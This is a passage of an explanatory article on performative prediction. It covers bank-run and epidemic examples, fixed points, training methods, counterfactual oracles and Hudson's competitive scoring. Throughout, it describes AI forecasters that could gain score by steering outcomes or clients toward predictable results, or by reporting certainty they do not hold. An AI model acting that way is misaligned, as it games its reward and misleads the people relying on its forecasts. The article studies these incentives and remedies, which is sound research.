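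But the weights now differ enormously across the probability scale. With K = 60, a small misreport near two thirds receives about 22,000 times the penalty of an equal one near one half. A model trained on this score would have almost no incentive to get the lower probabilities right, and a human expert would have too little incentive to spend an hour thinking about most questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that keeps the error this small has this defect, and that the differences in stakes grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

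With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small, because a forecaster can change its report in a direction that leaves the honest score, G, unchanged. The proof constructs a world in which this change shifts the real probabilities towards a higher score, so the forecaster gains by making it. For weak influence, the proven lower bound on the error is only about 0.013 times the influence, though the smallest achievable error may be larger.

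### Several accurate forecasts, or none

In another bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run after a report of q is

q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

Reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. The table adds the report that maximises the Brier score.

| Report | Probability of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
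| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

A forecaster restricted to accurate reports would be indifferent between giving a run a probability of 0.1, which would probably save the bank, and 0.9, which would probably destroy it. A forecaster free to maximise its score would report that a run is certain, which would make one almost certain. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, among accurate reports, a strictly proper score never gives the highest expected score to one that lies between others, such as 0.6 here. The score rewards predictable outcomes, regardless of what depositors want.

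Sometimes no report is accurate. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of Covid cases. If the stated probability of a large outbreak is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing and prevent it. Otherwise they do nothing and the outbreak happens, so every report from 0 to 1 is wrong. An accurate report is impossible here only because the response jumps at one half. If the outbreak's actual probability changes continuously with the report, there is at least one fixed point, a report that equals the probability it produces.

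A self-defeating forecast can do a lot of good. If reporting a 0.9 probability of an outbreak leads people to prevent it, the report gets a very poor Brier score, but the public is better off than it would have been after a report of 0.3.

### Which training methods find fixed points

Training can use the score in ways other than maximising it. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best response to the world it has produced, with that world held fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

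Suppose a developer retrains a forecaster after each round to report the frequency of bank runs in that round. A report of 0.9 leads to a frequency of 0.74, which becomes the next report. The following reports are 0.644 and 0.586, and later ones approach 0.5. In the example with three accurate reports, retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting report below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any starting report above it, so the eventual probability of a run depends on the first report.

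Small updates can have the same effect as full retraining, depending on what the developer differentiates. Suppose the report is 0.9. If the program holds the observed outcome fixed and calculates how a slightly different report would have scored, the average slope of the Brier score is 2(0.74 − 0.9) = −0.32, so the report falls towards 0.5. If the program instead estimates how the whole expected score changes, including the report's effect on the bank, the slope is +0.16 and the report rises towards 1.

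Oesterheld and colleagues classify several methods on this basis. Ordinary gradient training on observed outcomes leads to fixed points when it converges. ConfTuner's loss has a suitable form, since it scores every number the model might have written against one outcome. Policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, reinforce reports that score well. If each sampled report were published and had its own effect on the event, these methods would favour the score-maximising report. A search over training settings that kept whichever model scored best in live use would also favour that report, even if each model learned by the safer method, ordinary gradient training.

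Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a model in which prediction markets are relatively safe. When each trader has little weight, none gains much by moving the outcome, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

The forecasting models described earlier learned from past events, whose outcomes their reports could not change, so even policy-gradient training did not reward them for influence. This does not show how they would behave in use. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a predictor might still come to exploit its influence. It might internally compare possible reports by their expected scores, or it might have learned from historical data to pursue a high score and then do so where its reports affect outcomes. Competition between AI companies could also favour predictors whose forecasts happen to be self-fulfilling.

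### Forecasts for each possible action

A client can remove much of the influence by asking for a separate forecast for each possible action. In the Covid example, the forecaster could give one probability of an outbreak with social distancing and another without it. The accurate answers are 0 and 1, and they stay accurate whatever the policymakers decide. Climate scientists already make such forecasts when they project temperatures for several paths of emissions. The client could also treat publication as the action, and ask privately what would happen after each number it might publish.

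This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action. If people also stay at home because they read the forecast, the probability of the outcome without official distancing still depends on the forecast.

An ordinary proper score may not elicit accurate answers even when they exist, because the forecaster can steer the client towards an action with a predictable result, as the marketing expert did. Boeken and colleagues prove that this failure is general and offer two ways around it.

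One approach is to pay the forecaster an amount equal to the company's benefit from the outcome, plus a proper score too small to affect the choice of action. Suppose success is worth 1 to the company, and campaign A succeeds with probability 0.6 and campaign B with probability 0.1. Let the extra payment be 0.4 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest forecaster expects 0.904, while one who steers the company to B expects at most 0.464. To set the weight on the score, the company has to know the smallest amount by which the values of its options could differ. If two options might differ by only 0.01, the weight must be below 0.01, which leaves little reward for stating an accurate probability.

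The other is to subtract the uncertainty from the loss, so that the forecaster gains nothing by reducing it. This requires several outcomes under the same forecast, for example from n similar banks with separate customers. If a share s of them suffer a run after a report of q, the loss is

(s − q)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The expected loss is exactly (q − p(q))², the penalty for misreporting, even with only two banks. In the original example, this is 0.04 for a report of 1 and 0 for a report of 0.5, so the accurate report is again best. If several reports are accurate, they all have the same expected loss. The method does not work for an event that happens only once, such as a particular election.

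### Audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) asks whether the threat of an audit could keep a forecaster honest. In Chan's main model, publishing the report moves the probability part of the way from its original value towards the reported one. The bank example above fits this model, with an original probability of 0.5 that moves 60% of the way. The forecaster receives a proper score but expects a penalty of m times the squared distance between its report and the original probability.

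In the bank example, any m above 0.2 makes 0.5 the best report, but only because the original probability is one half. If it is 0.7, the best report is 0.85 when m is 1 and 0.712 when m is 10. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes honesty best unless the original probability is 0, one half or 1. At any other probability, a small enough exaggeration gains more than the penalty takes away, as with an adviser who has a stake in the report.

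Chan proposes dropping the proper score. If the forecaster instead gets a fixed reward minus an audit penalty, its report can affect only the penalty, so honesty is best at any positive penalty. But to base penalties on a report's distance from the true probability, the auditor must already know something about that probability. Chan also leaves open how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

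Honesty here means reporting the probability the event had before the forecast was published, and publication can make that report wrong. In another of Chan's models, extreme forecasts make an election closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate starts with a 0.9 probability of winning, publishing that forecast lowers the probability to 0.644. A public forecast of about 0.78 would be accurate, but the audit would penalise it for differing from the original 0.9.

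### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that are hidden from everyone until the event is over, so a scored forecast cannot influence its own outcome. A random device occasionally selects a forecast to hide, and the forecaster does not know in advance which ones it will select. The forecaster therefore does best to report the probability that the event would have if nobody read the forecast.

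In the election example, that is 0.9. When the device lets the forecast through, the public reads a number that is wrong because it was published. For an epidemic, policymakers may want this kind of forecast, since knowing what will happen if nobody reacts helps them decide whether to react. For a share price or an election, it may mislead people.

If the device hides one epidemic warning in a hundred, policymakers will sometimes lack a warning that could have saved lives, but if it hides fewer, the forecaster gets less feedback. The method also removes only the incentive to influence events that comes from the score, so a forecaster with an outside stake in those events still has a reason to influence them.

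### Competition between predictors

Hudson's remedy uses two or more predictors, each of which gives the probability of the outcome under every action the client might take. After the client acts, each predictor receives Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive reward, which is its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The rewards add up to zero, so a predictor that steers the client towards an action whose outcome is easy to predict raises its rivals' scores as much as its own.

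Suppose the company believes whichever predictor is more optimistic about each of the two campaigns. If both predictors report 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the company runs B and both rewards are zero. Either predictor could instead report the true 0.6 for A, and the company would run A. The honest predictor's expected Brier loss would then be 0.24 and its rival's 0.60, so the honest predictor's expected reward would be 0.36. This incentive to deviate makes the joint lie unstable. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the company takes its best action and receives a truthful prediction about it, without having to assign a value to each outcome. The predictors may still be somewhat wrong about actions that the company doesn't take.

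Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores can do this, so a developer is unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. It also requires forecasts for each action, because competition alone does not remove a forecast's direct influence on the event. In the original bank example, suppose one predictor reports 1 and a rival reports 0.5, but the newspaper prints only the first forecast. The probability of a run then becomes 0.8, and the exaggerated forecast wins with an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for the rival's.

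Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training rewarded manipulation because it included the effect of each prediction on the choice of action. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions they induced but much less accurate over all actions, and the benefit to the client stopped growing early. Accuracy over all actions and the client's benefit both kept rising with competition. In another test, competition between two varied predictions from one network removed manipulation the network had already learned, faster than training that ignored the effect on the client.

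Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment with language models, on this remedy or the others. Such an experiment would have to let the models' reports change the outcomes used to score them, which is impossible when training on old news.

### When believing makes it likelier

Philosophers have studied a version of the problem that involves no report. In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves considers cases in which a person's beliefs affect the facts. In one case, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence improves his chance of success. If his credence in success is x, his chance of success is also x, so every credence he could have is accurate in the sense of matching the chance. His expected Brier loss is x(1 − x), which is zero both when he is sure of landing safely and when he is sure of falling, so accuracy alone doesn't favor the belief that would save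 his life.

In a stranger case, Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out to play with probability 1 − c/2, where c is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, and her expected Brier loss over all eleven claims is at least 2.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her total loss is 1, all from her false belief about the first child.

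If rational beliefs are those with the highest expected accuracy, it seems Emily should deny what she sees. Most people would call that irrational, which suggests that a belief should be based on the evidence for it rather than on how much it improves the accuracy of other beliefs. In Greaves's case, this conflict arises only because Emily has beliefs about several claims. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for reports, it can arise with a single claim.

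They also connect their two kinds of solution to theories that Greaves compares. An evidential theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, corresponds to maximising the score, which favours 0 or 1 in the bank example. A causal theory in which the person keeps reconsidering until her choice is stable leads to the fixed point of 0.5. The difference matters more for a belief than for a report. An AI can report that a run is certain while privately assigning it a probability of 0.8, but a person who knew how her belief affected the bank could not be certain of a run without ignoring that knowledge.
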